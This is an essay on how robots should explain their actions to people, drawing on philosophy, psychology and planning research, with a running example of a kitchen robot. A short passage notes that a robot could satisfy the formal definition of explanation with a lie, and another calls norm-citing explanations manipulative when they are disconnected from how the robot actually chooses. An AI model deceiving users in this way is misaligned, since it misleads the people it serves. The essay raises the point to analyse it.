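Marfil and colleagues place "Why am I going to do it?" at the level of doing and "Why did I do this instead of that?" at the level of imagining. This division seems too neat, because a user who sees the robot set off for the pantry already has the fridge in mind as an alternative. Even a question about a trip in progress can therefore call for an answer about what the robot would otherwise have done. Marfil and colleagues compare nine robot systems, of which six reach only the level of doing and three reach imagining.

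Two of those three differ in what they change. A method by Krarup and colleagues turns "why A instead of B?" into a constraint that the plan must contain B, then compares the new plan with the original. In the kitchen, the new plan would have the robot try the fridge first, and the comparison would show that this takes 65 seconds on average instead of 50. A method by Gjærum and colleagues looks for a different state of the world in which the robot would have acted differently. It would show that the robot would have gone to the fridge if the chance of a drink there had been above 0.4. Comparing plans suits a user who suspects the robot of wasting time, while the second method suits a user who wants the robot to go to the fridge tomorrow and needs to know what would change its choice.

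### How people explain behaviour

Causal explanations apply to both robots and thermometers. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that when people explain what others do, they first distinguish between what someone did intentionally and what merely happened. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, list the four kinds of explanation in his theory. The table splits reasons into beliefs and desires.

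| Kind of explanation | What it accounts for | What the robot might say |
|---|---|---|
| Reason: a belief | why it chose the act | "I thought the fridge was empty." |
| Reason: a desire | why it chose the act | "I wanted to get you a cold drink quickly." |
| Causal history of a reason | where the belief or desire came from | "My camera recorded your brother taking the can." |
| Enabling factor | how the act succeeded | "I could reach the bottle because it was on the low shelf." |
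| Cause | something unintended | "The bottle slipped because my gripper was wet." |

People often leave out "I thought" and state only what they thought, as in "the fridge was empty". This is why "your brother drank the can" can be read as either a cause or a reason. The shorter form is usually fine, but a robot that uses it is claiming that the can is actually gone. If the visitor has put a new one in the fridge, "the fridge was empty" is false, while "I thought the fridge was empty" is still true and tells the user what the robot got wrong.

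The causal history of a reason is most useful when the listener doubts the reason. A user who replies "what made you think that?" accepts that the robot acted on a belief and wants to know where the belief came from. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026) treats a robot's beliefs as needing explanation in their own right. It points out that the causes may lie in a sequence of earlier decisions, and that the robot has to trace them despite noise and uncertainty.

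To explain an accident, a robot has to give its cause, which it may have to discover first. Marfil and colleagues imagine a robot that carries an object while following someone, hits a pothole it hadn't seen and drops the object. The robot's beliefs and goals would not explain why it dropped the object, since it had no belief about the pothole. They suggest that the robot replay the event in an internal simulator, trying bumps of various sizes and positions, and keep the one that best reproduces what its sensors recorded. So far this is a proposal, and they consider translating between the simulator's numbers and the robot's concepts one of the hardest parts.

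### What people expect a robot to say

In 2019, Malle and the HRI researcher Maartje de Graaf compared how people explain robot and human behaviour. Thellman and de Graaf cite this work as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for both. People can use these tools in different proportions for each, so this doesn't mean they see robots and humans as equally thoughtful.

De Graaf and Malle had already argued, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports, that because people give artificial agents human traits, they will expect explanations in the same terms that they use for people. The expectation does not necessarily follow, because someone might say that a robot "wants" to reach the kitchen and still expect the robot itself to talk about sensors.

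Kopecka and Such (2025) asked people about this more directly in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*. They showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots, 60 per robot, and described it as an autonomous household helper. Each person read 10 actions, chosen at random from a list of 26, and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot. Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied thinking, desire, perception, feeling or choice. A second researcher independently sorted half of the 1,800 answers and mostly agreed.

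| Robot | Human-likeness, out of 100 | Anthropomorphic explanations |
|---|---|---|
| HSR, a Toyota robot with one arm | 9.85 | 64% |
| Nao, a humanoid made by Aldebaran | 45.92 | 72% |
| Nadine, made to look like a woman | 96.95 | 74% |

The effect of appearance was statistically significant but weak (a correlation of 0.18), and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the many comparisons they made. There was only one robot at each level, so some other feature of HSR or Nadine could also account for the difference. It is more striking that all three robots, even the one that looked least human, mostly drew explanations of this kind. Only four answers mentioned feelings. People used technical language more often for HSR, saying for example that the dark had triggered its sensors.

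These percentages probably overstate how much people want to hear "I believed" and "I wanted". "The fridge was empty" counted as anthropomorphic because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted as a desire, though neither answer uses a word like "believe" or "want". Many of the published examples also describe the robot in the third person, as in "The robot wants to look after the user's health". The survey's final wording included "Why did the robot do it?", so some participants may have been explaining the robot's actions themselves rather than writing what it should say. Kopecka and Such add that the explanations people expect may not be the ones they prefer or find most useful.

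People's preference between mental and mechanical explanations can change when researchers offer them both. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, people saw photographs of the humanoid robot iCub and judged which kind of explanation better suited its behaviour. Their answers leaned somewhat towards the mechanical. Kopecka and Such suggest that people spontaneously credit robots with minds but become more cautious when asked directly, which would fit both results.

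Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, measured how useful people found different explanations of a robot's surprising actions. In their opening example, a user asks a robot to clear cups from a table, and it goes to open the dishwasher first. Thirty-three people from several universities read three to six kitchen scenarios, each with a surprising action, and rated six explanations of each action from 1 to 5.

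| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| the key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| the same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| its overall goal | 1.59 |
| the action alone | 1.53 |

The sample was small and the participants only read about the robot, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings in the table is very large. The overall goal probably scored badly because the user had set it. These ratings are a better guide for designers than a general preference for beliefs or desires, because designers can use them to focus on the circumstance that decided the robot's choice.

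### May a robot say "I believed" and "I wanted"?

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of nature, and the design stance is to assume that the thing will work as its makers intended. The intentional stance is to treat it as having beliefs and desires and to expect it to act sensibly on them. Dennett's example was a chess computer. Its moves are too complex to predict from its circuits or code, but an opponent can often anticipate them by assuming that it wants to win.

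People can say that a computer wants something without thinking that it really does. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, quotes Dennett's remark that his definition "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires". On this view, "I thought the fridge was empty" is simply an efficient way to tell the user what the robot will do next and what would change that. Thellman and de Graaf also favour explanations in the language of beliefs and desires, because people already know how to use it.

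But Dennett's argument is about what observers may say. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of someone saying that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen. The speaker presumably knows they are speaking loosely. A robot that says "I want to go to the kitchen" appears to be reporting on itself, so a listener has less reason to treat this as a figure of speech.

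The words can also suggest abilities that the robot doesn't have. A person who wants to bring someone a cold drink might borrow one from a neighbour, put a warm bottle in the freezer or notice that the other person has fallen asleep and no longer needs it. The pantry robot can do only what its decision model contains, but a user who hears "I wanted to get you a cold drink" may expect it to do things like these too.

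Thellman and de Graaf found that some people do overestimate robots. They showed 155 people a video in which a person distracted a robot called Pepper and moved a ball from under one cup to another. Of these viewers, 19% explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots act on such beliefs about other minds. These viewers were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later bargaining task, so the impression seems to have affected how they treated it. However, nothing in Thellman and de Graaf's account suggests that Pepper's wording caused the impression, so the experiment can't show whether banning "I believed" would help. In Cosmos' *Showing what we think about robots*, the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke likewise warns of "overly anthropomorphic attributions", though he accepts that robots are often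 easy to interpret in human terms.

Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, take a position between the two. They want robots to help people adopt whichever way of thinking suits the event, and to say clearly whether it had intentional reasons or unintentional causes. Suppose a care robot advises an elderly person to rest, and the person can't tell whether this is real advice or a malfunction. If the robot says that it measured a raised heart rate and heavy breathing, the person can go on treating the advice as an attempt to help. If a sensor has failed, the robot should say so, and the person would have to stop looking for an intention behind the advice. Papagni and Koeszegi also want robots to explain their abilities and limits to new users, which would reduce the danger of describing robots in mental terms.

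Their position is sensible, but it leaves open when a robot has anything that deserves to be called a belief. A reasonable test is whether the robot's software stores the belief and the robot would have acted differently without it. A robot that meets this test can say "I thought the fridge was probably empty", and an inspector can check the claim. The word "probably" belongs there because the estimate was 0.1, not zero. If a neural network chose the route and nobody has found anything in it that meets the test, the robot shouldn't claim the belief. It could still say "I would have gone to the fridge if I hadn't seen your brother take the can", if someone had tested this.

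"I wanted" needs more care because it suggests feelings as well as goals. "I was trying to get you a cold drink quickly" gives the same information with less risk of implying feelings. Banning all mental words would also have a drawback, since "I thought" is the shortest way for a robot to admit that it may have been wrong.

### Purposes, norms and justifications

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that robots that live among people should explain more than the causes of their actions. People may ask how a robot came to act, what it was trying to achieve and which social rules it was taking into account. Arnold and colleagues call these the causal, purposive and justificatory sides of explanation.

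One of their cases shows why the first two may not be enough. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waited for a crossing light where the kerb slopes down to the road, and trapped a student in a wheelchair on the street. The robot could truthfully have said that the light was red and that it was trying to cross. Neither statement would have addressed the student's complaint that the robot was in the way. According to Arnold and colleagues, a robot with no concept of blocking others can't take a rule against it into account, so the designers have to deal with the problem afterwards.

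In another of their examples, a robot with a low battery stays where it is because a child is standing in front of its charging station. If it says only that it failed to recharge, people will think it is broken. They need to hear that driving to the station would have risked hitting the child.

A robot can mention such a rule honestly only if the rule affects what it does. Arnold and colleagues describe a shopping robot that has to leave a shop with as many items as possible but must not steal. They write the ban in a formal language:

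$$\forall x.\; G\,\neg(\text{holding}(x) \wedge \neg\text{bought}(x) \wedge \text{leftStore})$$

Here $G$ means "now and at every later time", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". Under this formula, the robot must never be outside the shop holding something it hasn't bought. This rule has a higher priority than collecting items, so no number of extra items can outweigh a single theft. (Rules with equal priority have weights, and the robot can trade them off.) The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot can afford either but not both. If it comes back with only the glasses, it can truthfully say that it couldn't afford both and has a rule against stealing.

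If the software contained no such rule, the same sentence would be a pretence. Arnold and colleagues call explanations like "I'm just trying to help" manipulative when the norm they mention has no necessary connection to how the robot chooses. Robots with written rules can meet this strict standard more easily. A network trained on thousands of examples of polite behaviour might avoid blocking wheelchairs quite reliably without containing any identifiable rule. Its makers could report how it behaves in tests, but the robot couldn't honestly say that it had consulted a norm.

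The word "justificatory" is also a little misleading, because Arnold and colleagues insist that explanations are not justifications. To explain an act by mentioning a norm is to describe why the act happened, not to argue that it was right or permitted, and the norm may be a bad one.

For example, the user who was saving the pantry bottle for guests might ask why the robot didn't check first. "I ask before opening anything marked as reserved, and nobody had marked this bottle" is an explanation, if the robot has such a rule. "You needed it more than your guests did" is a justification. The user could accept the explanation and still think the robot should have asked. The justification might be correct, but unlike the explanation, it wouldn't tell the user how to stop the robot from opening the next bottle they want to save.

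### A rule for choosing

The robot should first check whether its decision process selected the behaviour. If so, it should give the reason that decided the choice. If not, it should give the cause of the behaviour. When the listener questions the reason, the robot should say where the reason came from. When the listener asks how the robot managed to do something, it should name what made the action possible. When the listener objects that the robot broke a social rule, it should say which social rules it actually took into account, or that it took none into account.

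How a listener responds often gives away a wrong choice.

| Wrong choice | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| a cause in place of a reason | "My planner sent a command to turn left." | The user asks "But what for?" |
| a goal in place of the belief that mattered | "I wanted to get you a drink." | The user says "I know, I asked you to." |
| an enabling factor in place of a reason | "The pantry door was open." | The user says "So was the fridge." |
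| a reason in place of a cause | "I wanted to put the bottle on the floor." | The user tells the robot not to do it again, and nobody checks the gripper. |
| a justification in place of an explanation | "It was the best thing for everyone." | The user argues about whether it was, and still can't say what led to it. |

Giving a reason for an accident is probably the most dangerous of these mistakes, because the user may be satisfied while the fault remains. Arnold and colleagues point out that dropping something by accident is very different from dropping it because of a mistaken belief that the user said to. A dropped bottle ends up on the floor in both cases, so the robot can't choose the right explanation from the result alone. If the gripper slipped, the robot should say so, and someone can dry or repair it. If the robot misheard an order, it should state its belief and how it formed: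 "I thought you said 'drop it', because the kettle was boiling while you were talking."

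## Finding what the listener does not yet know

A robot that has chosen a reason still has to decide how much of it to say. The full reason for the trip to the pantry includes two travel times, a 10% chance of finding a drink in the fridge and the availability of ice to cool the bottle. The user may already know some of this. If explaining means giving listeners knowledge they lack, as several philosophers and psychologists have argued, the robot has to work out what each listener doesn't know.

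### Explaining as an act

The philosopher Peter Achinstein grouped explaining with acts such as warning and promising, which people perform by saying something with a certain intention. According to Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Achinstein held that people who explain something intend their words to make it understandable and believe that the words correctly answer a question about it. The intention matters because people can use the same sentence for different purposes. A doctor might say "He drank too much last night" to explain why John feels ill, while John's wife might say it to criticise him. "Your brother drank the can" could also be an explanation or a complaint.

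According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Achinstein counted answers to who-, what-, when- and where-questions as explanations too. This suits household robots, since only about one in ten of the questions people wanted to ask them began with "why". But Achinstein excluded correct answers that the listener can't make sense of. For example, a speed of 186,000 miles per second means little to someone who can't compare it with anything, so it helps more to say that light could go round the Earth seven and a half times in a second. Similarly, "the can is probably gone" is more useful to most users than "0.1".

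The listener's purpose also limits which explanations are useful. Someone who asks why the power is off at home usually wants it back on, so an accurate lecture on the physics of electric currents would not help. One objection in the encyclopedia is that Achinstein never made clear which answers have enough content. Another is that a statement may give the listener a belief without giving them knowledge.

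A strict reader of Achinstein might also conclude that robots can't explain anything, because it's doubtful that they intend anything. Gaszczyk, in *Helping others to understand*, imagines a teacher who reads a textbook aloud without understanding it. The teacher arguably isn't explaining, but the class may still understand the subject as a result. A user waiting for a drink is in much the same position as the class. For practical purposes, then, it seems enough for the robot's software to choose words for their expected effect on the user.

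The psychologist Tania Lombrozo pointed out that an explanation is both a process and a product. The product is the answer itself, such as "Your brother drank the can." The process includes noticing that the user is puzzled, finding out what they are missing and seeing whether the answer helped. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* separates a cognitive process of working out why something happened from a social process of conveying it to someone. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) assigns the cognitive process to the listener, who looks for the best cause in what the explainer has said, whereas the psychologist Denis Hilton's earlier account, which Miller draws on, assigns it to the explainer. Both the explainer and the listener have some thinking to do, since the robot has to find the missing can in its records and the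 user has to see why a missing can makes the pantry the better choice.

On these accounts, an explanation must answer a why-question and also teach the listener something. "Because your brother drank the can" meets van Fraassen's definition of an answer even when the robot says it to the brother, who learns nothing from it. If explaining means transferring knowledge, the robot hasn't explained the trip to him.

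Skow argues in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)* that a philosophical theory of explanation should not be judged by whether the explanations it describes produce understanding. Such a theory only tries to say what counts as an answer to a why-question, and someone can know the answer and still not understand. This seems right, but a robot also has to choose which of the relevant answers to give, and that depends on who is listening.

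### What conversation requires

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, holds that explanations have to follow the same rules as other conversation, as set out by the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice thought that listeners can assume a rational speaker is trying to cooperate, and so is trying to be truthful and informative (Allott, 2018, *Conversational implicature*). His four rules, or maxims, are easy to apply to a kitchen robot.

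| Maxim | What it asks of the speaker | An answer that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| quality | Say only what you believe to be true. | "Your brother drank the can," when the robot only saw him near the fridge. |
| quantity | Say as much as the listener needs and no more. | A list of everything the camera recorded at breakfast. |
| relation | Keep to what is relevant. | "There's a box in the way of the laundry room." |
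| manner | Be clear and orderly. | "Target object probability at location 1 is 0.1." |

*Explainable AI* (2017) suggests that visual explanations should have similar properties. The maxim of quantity is the hardest for a robot to follow, because the right amount depends on what the listener already knows. Saying too much can waste time, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) points out that explaining something to people who already understand it can also suggest that they don't. An adult may reasonably feel insulted if a robot explains that ice makes drinks cold.

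People differ in how well they fit their explanations to what the enquirer knows. *Attribution in conversational context* reports an experiment in which people who pay close attention to how they come across to others were no more likely than anyone else to do this, and if anything less likely. A robot that copied an average person's explanations might therefore not learn to do it.

### What the explanation has to change

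Sakai and Nagai put the idea of filling a gap into symbols. They start with the robot's own planning, which turns a decision model and a constraint into a plan:

$$\mathbb{A}^R: \Pi^R \times \tau^R \to \pi^R$$

The robot needs a second set of symbols for its estimates of the user's mental state. In these, the superscript marks who holds the estimate (the robot, $R$) and the subscript marks whom it is about (the user, $U$).

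| Symbol | What it stands for | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $\Pi^R$ | the robot's decision model | 20 seconds to the fridge, 50 for the pantry, a 0.1 chance of a can, ice available |
| $\tau^R$ | the constraint on the plan | a cold drink in the shortest average time |
| $\mathbb{A}^R$ | the robot's planning method | compare the averages |
| $\pi^R$ | the robot's plan | go to the pantry and pour over ice |
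| $\Pi^R_U$ | the robot's estimate of the user's decision model | the can is almost certainly in the fridge, and there is no ice |
| $\tau^R_U$, $\mathbb{A}^R_U$ | its estimates of the user's constraint and planning method | the same as the robot's |
| $\pi^R_U$ | the plan it thinks the user expects | try the fridge first |
| $\epsilon$ | the explanation | whatever closes the gap |

The robot has something to explain when $\pi^R \neq \pi^R_U$, meaning that its plan differs from the one it thinks the user expects. An explanation $\epsilon$ then has to satisfy

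$$\Pi^R_U + \epsilon \to \hat{\Pi}^R_U \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{A}^R_U: \hat{\Pi}^R_U \times \tau^R_U \to \pi^R$$

The robot adds the explanation to its estimate of the user's model to get a corrected model, $\hat{\Pi}^R_U$. The explanation works if the user's way of planning, applied to the corrected model, leads to the robot's plan. The user no longer has to take the trip to the pantry on trust, because they would now have made the same choice.

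This is why $\epsilon$ can't be the plan $\pi^R$. The plan is the output of the calculation, but the explanation has to change the inputs. A user who hears "I'm going to the pantry, and I'll pour the bottle over ice" knows what will happen, but still believes that there is a cold can 20 seconds away. A trusting user might guess from the announcement that the can is gone, but might equally guess that the fridge is broken.

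The formula does not require $\epsilon$ to be true. "Your sister drank the can" would correct the estimate just as well as the truth about the brother, so a robot that used this definition alone could satisfy it with a lie.

### Four requirements

From this definition, Sakai and Nagai derive four things that an explaining robot needs:

1. It has a decision model that people can interpret, and preferably one that it can learn without human help.
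2. It can estimate the listener's decision model and way of planning.
3. It can pick out the information that the listener needs in order to arrive at the robot's plan.
4. It can put this information into words or images.

Their example for the second requirement is the instruction "open the door". Most adults know that a locked front door needs a key, but a toddler whose parents have always opened it may not know this and needs to be told to put the key in, turn it to the left and pull.

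To meet the third requirement, many methods mark a moment as important when the best available action is much better than the worst. This can miss an essential step, such as picking up a cup before pouring, if the gap between actions is small at that point. An earlier method by Sakai, Nagai and two colleagues instead estimates how much each step affects the chance of reaching the goal, but it takes a lot of computation.

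The fourth requirement is harder to meet than it looks because the listener may not interpret the information as the robot intended. Sakai and Nagai replace $\epsilon$ in the strict version of their formula with $dec(enc(\epsilon))$, where the robot encodes the information and the listener decodes it. If the robot says that the can "might be gone", a user could take this to mean a 60% chance that it is still there, and would still try the fridge. "Probably gone" is closer to the robot's estimate of 0.1.

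Sakai and Nagai sorted 25 existing methods by these four requirements. None covered more than two, and only four methods dealt with the second requirement. They concluded in 2021 that no proposed model performed well at estimating a person's mental state. That estimate is the formula's weakest point, because the whole formula depends on it.

### Model reconciliation

The idea comes from research on automated planning. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argued that earlier planning systems had mostly explained their plans in terms of their own models, in effect a "soliloquy". Such explanations work for an expert who is debugging the system and knows its model. Anyone else may judge the plan by a different model, so the explanation should address the differences between the two.

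Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. Asked to move a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger sees a pointless extra step. They need only one correction to understand it, which is that driving requires a tucked arm.

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if the robot's plan is the best one in the listener's corrected model. Write $\pi^*$ for the robot's plan, $\widehat{M}$ for the corrected model, $C(\pi^*, \widehat{M})$ for what the plan costs in that model and $C^*_{\widehat{M}}$ for the cost of the cheapest plan there:

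$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

A minimally complete explanation is a complete one that makes as few corrections as possible. To find it, a program starts from the listener's model and tries corrections one at a time, then in pairs and so on, until the robot's plan is the best one under the corrected model. It considers only corrections that agree with the robot's own model, which rules out the story about the sister.

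They compare this with two simpler explanations. The robot can list every difference between the models, which is always complete but may be very long. Or it can list only the differences that concern actions in its plan, which may leave out the difference that made another plan look better.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the listener learns more. Suppose the person watching Fetch later finds out that driving also requires a lowered body, but doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it automatically. They will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again. To prevent this, the robot could explain both facts at the start. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation minimally monotonic if it is the shortest one that still holds whatever else the listener learns about the robot's model. This kind of explanation is better for a robot that will live with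 the same people for years, though the listener has to take in a little more.

The search can be slow because each extra difference doubles the number of possible sets. In one test problem about stacking blocks, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The listener needed only two or three facts out of ten in the block problems, but four or five out of five in a delivery problem.

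*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan the best plan in that model too.

### The smallest explanation for the pantry trip

Suppose the user bought the can last night and puts the chance that it is still in the fridge at 0.95. In the user's model, trying the fridge first takes

$$20 + 0.05 \times 50 = 22.5 \text{ seconds on average}$$

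The pantry takes 50 and is quicker only if the chance of a can is below 0.4, so the user would have to lower their estimate a lot before they expected the pantry to be quicker.

The user is missing two other facts. First, there is ice in a freezer next to the pantry. Without the ice, a drink from the pantry would be warm, which isn't what the user asked for. Second, a box in the hall forces the robot to take a detour whenever it goes to the laundry room. The two models do differ on this, but it has nothing to do with drinks.

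The robot can tell the user any combination of the three facts, so there are eight possible sets. We assume that the user believes the robot and adopts its estimate of 0.1 when told that the can is probably gone.

| What the robot tells | Fridge first, in the user's model | Pantry, in the user's model | Does the pantry trip follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 22.5 seconds, very likely cold | 50 seconds, warm | no |
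| can | 65 seconds, small chance of a cold drink | 50 seconds, warm | no |
| ice | 22.5 seconds, cold | 50 seconds, cold | no |
| detour | 22.5 seconds, very likely cold | 50 seconds, warm | no |
| can and ice | 65 seconds, cold | 50 seconds, cold | yes |
| can and detour | 65 seconds, small chance of a cold drink | 50 seconds, warm | no |
| ice and detour | 22.5 seconds, cold | 50 seconds, cold | no |
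| all three | 65 seconds, cold | 50 seconds, cold | yes |

Two sets of facts work, and the smaller one has two: "The can's probably gone, and there's ice by the pantry." (The 2017 method treats each fact as true or false, so using probabilities here extends it slightly.) Listing only the differences that concern the robot's plan would have included just the ice. The user would then know how they would get a cold drink, but not why the robot had walked past the fridge.

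The smallest set is different for the brother. He knows the can is gone, so if the trip puzzles him, he probably doesn't know about the ice. "There's ice" is then a complete explanation. The plan is the same for both listeners, and the explanation changes only because their models differ.

The assumption that the user believes the robot is a strong one. Sakai and Nagai acknowledge that people don't easily give up firm convictions, and write that the listener must at least trust the explainer fully. The robot needs less than full trust here. Suppose the user thinks the robot reports a missing can 90% of the time when the can is missing, and 5% of the time when it isn't. A user who first put the chance of a can at 0.95 should still put it at about 0.51 after the report, and would look in the fridge. If the user thought the robot reported a can missing only 3% of the time when it was there,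 the chance would fall to about 0.39, just low enough for the user to try the pantry instead. A less reliable robot could add evidence, such as a photo of the empty shelf.

The smallest set also isn't always unique. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some corrections more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. Research on people's preferences offers some help in choosing between them. Sakai and Nagai report that people like explanations that have fewer causes and don't predict effects nobody has observed. "Your brother drank it" fits the second preference better than "a burglar took it", which would lead the user to expect a broken window.

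### How people explained and judged plans

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the approach with people in a simulated search and rescue mission. A robot moves through a damaged building while a human commander follows its route on a map from before the disaster. The damage has closed some paths and opened others, so a sensible route may look strange on the commander's map.

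In the first study, participants played the robot and explained 12 routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's map. Twelve people only had to show that a route was possible and the best available, and most of them marked every difference between the maps. Another ten people also had to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. The first group may not have been selective because the maps had few differences and nobody was in a hurry.

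Participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes, and some compared the route's cost with that of alternatives. Some also limited their explanations to the routes the teammate was likely to have in mind, which can make an explanation shorter. For example, if the user wrongly believed there was also a can in the garage, a complete explanation would have to mention the garage, but an answer to "why not the fridge?" could leave it out.

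In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each map, they had to decide whether the robot's route was the best or merely good enough. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. When people asked for an explanation, they mostly judged the route correctly. They also tended to notice when an explanation showed that a route was possible but not that it was the best.

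This is encouraging, but the robot knew exactly which map each person had, and a household robot would never have that information. The published results on correct judgements cover only the rounds in which people asked for an explanation, so they don't show how much the explanations improved on people's own guesses. The participants were also aged 19 to 31 and nearly all male.

The study also compared explaining a plan with choosing one that needs no explanation. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. The difference is approximate because the averages come from partly different maps. In the kitchen, the robot could avoid explaining by trying the fridge first, as the user expects. This would take 15 seconds longer on average, while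 telling the user that the can is probably gone and there is ice takes about three seconds.

Chakraborti and colleagues noticed that an explanation can be shorter if it comes after the robot has acted. Someone who thought rubble was blocking a corridor can work out that it isn't there after watching the robot drive through. Similarly, a user already holding a glass full of ice needs to hear only about the can.

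### True beliefs without understanding

A listener can accept every fact in a complete explanation and still be puzzled. Gaszczyk gives the example of a student who collects a hundred true statements about evolution without understanding it. Understanding also requires grasping how the statements fit together.

In the kitchen example, the missing connection is a calculation. Suppose the robot's words leave the user believing that there is a 30% chance of a can in the fridge and that there is plenty of ice. Trying the fridge first would then take 55 seconds on average, while going to the pantry would still take 50. By the formal definition, the robot has explained its trip. But hardly anyone would do this calculation while waiting for a drink, and a quick look in the fridge sounds sensible, so the user still thinks the robot made a silly choice despite having the right beliefs.

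This problem comes from assuming that the person can plan as well as the robot, an assumption that Chakraborti and colleagues state. When the assumption is false, the robot has to give part of its reasoning along with the facts. Here, it could say that looking in the fridge takes 20 seconds and would save only 15 on average. The participants who added cost comparisons to their maps may have felt a similar need.

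Gaszczyk goes further and argues that an explanation can produce real understanding even if parts of it are false, as when an expert simplifies a subject for children. Achinstein would not have accepted this. The robot's statement "the fridge is empty" is such a simplification. It leads the user to the right choice about the pantry, but it could also lead them to buy another can when one is still at the back of the shelf.

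### When the robot misjudges the listener

For their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot has the person's model, in the same format as its own. They say a real robot would have to learn that model. A robot that learns it incorrectly can search perfectly and still give a poor explanation.

It may credit the listener with too much knowledge. If the robot assumes that the user knows about the ice, it will say only that the can is probably gone, and the user will expect a warm drink. Or it may credit them with too little, and tell them things they know. The first mistake is usually worse, though it is also easier to notice, because the user is likely to ask about the warm drink. Suppose that mentioning the ice takes two seconds, and that a user who doesn't know about it would otherwise spend ten seconds asking. The robot should then mention the ice whenever it thinks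 there is more than a 20% chance that the user doesn't know. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out how irritating the reminder becomes by the end of the week.)

A harder case is a user who has all the facts but wants something different. The user who was saving the pantry bottle for guests cares more about the bottle than about a 15-second difference. Sakai and Nagai's formula can account for this preference through $\tau^R_U$, but they mostly assume that the robot has estimated it correctly, and concede that estimating it in general is very difficult. If the robot assumes that the user only wants a fast drink, it will keep offering facts about the can that don't help.

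Letting the listener direct the explanation can reduce the guesswork. The method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) compares the robot's plan with the alternative the user asks about. The robot doesn't need to know beforehand what the user believes, but the user has to know what to ask. Someone who doesn't know there is ice in the house may not think to ask about it.

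### Explanations that both sides build

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explanation as a Social Practice* that the explainer and the listener construct an explanation together, and they object to the model of a knowledgeable explainer and a passive receiver. The explainer watches how well the listener is following and adjusts the next step. The listener helps determine what the explanation will be about by asking questions, objecting and showing what they have understood.

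Sakai and Nagai accept much of this in their discussion. They describe an explainer who infers the listener's state, says something, infers the new state and continues. The explainer's own beliefs sometimes change in the process. Their formula covers one step of that exchange. It keeps the robot's model $\Pi^R$ fixed and updates only the estimate of the user's model.

This can produce the wrong result. Suppose the user put a new can in the fridge at lunchtime while the robot was charging. The robot heads for the pantry, and when the user asks why, it says that the can is probably gone. By the formula, the explanation succeeds if the user now believes this, even though the robot is wrong. In a real conversation, the user would reply that there is a new can. The robot should then raise its estimate that the fridge holds a can, perhaps to 0.9, and turn round, because trying the fridge first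 would now take 25 seconds on average.

The 2017 paper allows for such a reply, since the person can either accept a correction or negotiate, and negotiating might change the robot's model. Marfil and colleagues likewise want robots to add explanations to their knowledge once people have confirmed them. So the formula still has a use despite the objection from Rohlfing and colleagues, because a robot needs some estimate of what the user is missing to give a sensible first answer. But it should treat that answer as a guess, and the user's reply as evidence about both the fridge and the user.

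A buyer can easily test for this by putting a can in the fridge out of the robot's sight, asking the robot why it is going to the pantry, and then mentioning the can. The robot fails if it just repeats its explanation.

### When people want an explanation, and how much

Even a well-chosen explanation is a nuisance to someone who doesn't want one. Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 people videos of robots in seven kinds of situation, including successes, errors and tasks the robot was unable to do. Participants rated how they would like the robot to respond, with options such as explaining why, apologising or asking for help. Explaining why was one of the two most popular responses in every situation except when the robot was doing its job successfully. The other responses suited a much narrower range of situations.

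This fits the idea that people want explanations when a robot does something they didn't expect, though surprise isn't the only trigger. In the rescue game, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the penalties for wrong answers and the effort of checking a route. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so a robot that explains itself equally often to everyone would probably suit neither group.

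Timing also matters. Sakai and Nagai suggest that a robot should say nothing if the user isn't interested, and wait if the user is busy with something important. They propose treating an explanation as an action the robot can choose, like driving or pouring, so that it can weigh the benefit of speaking against the interruption.

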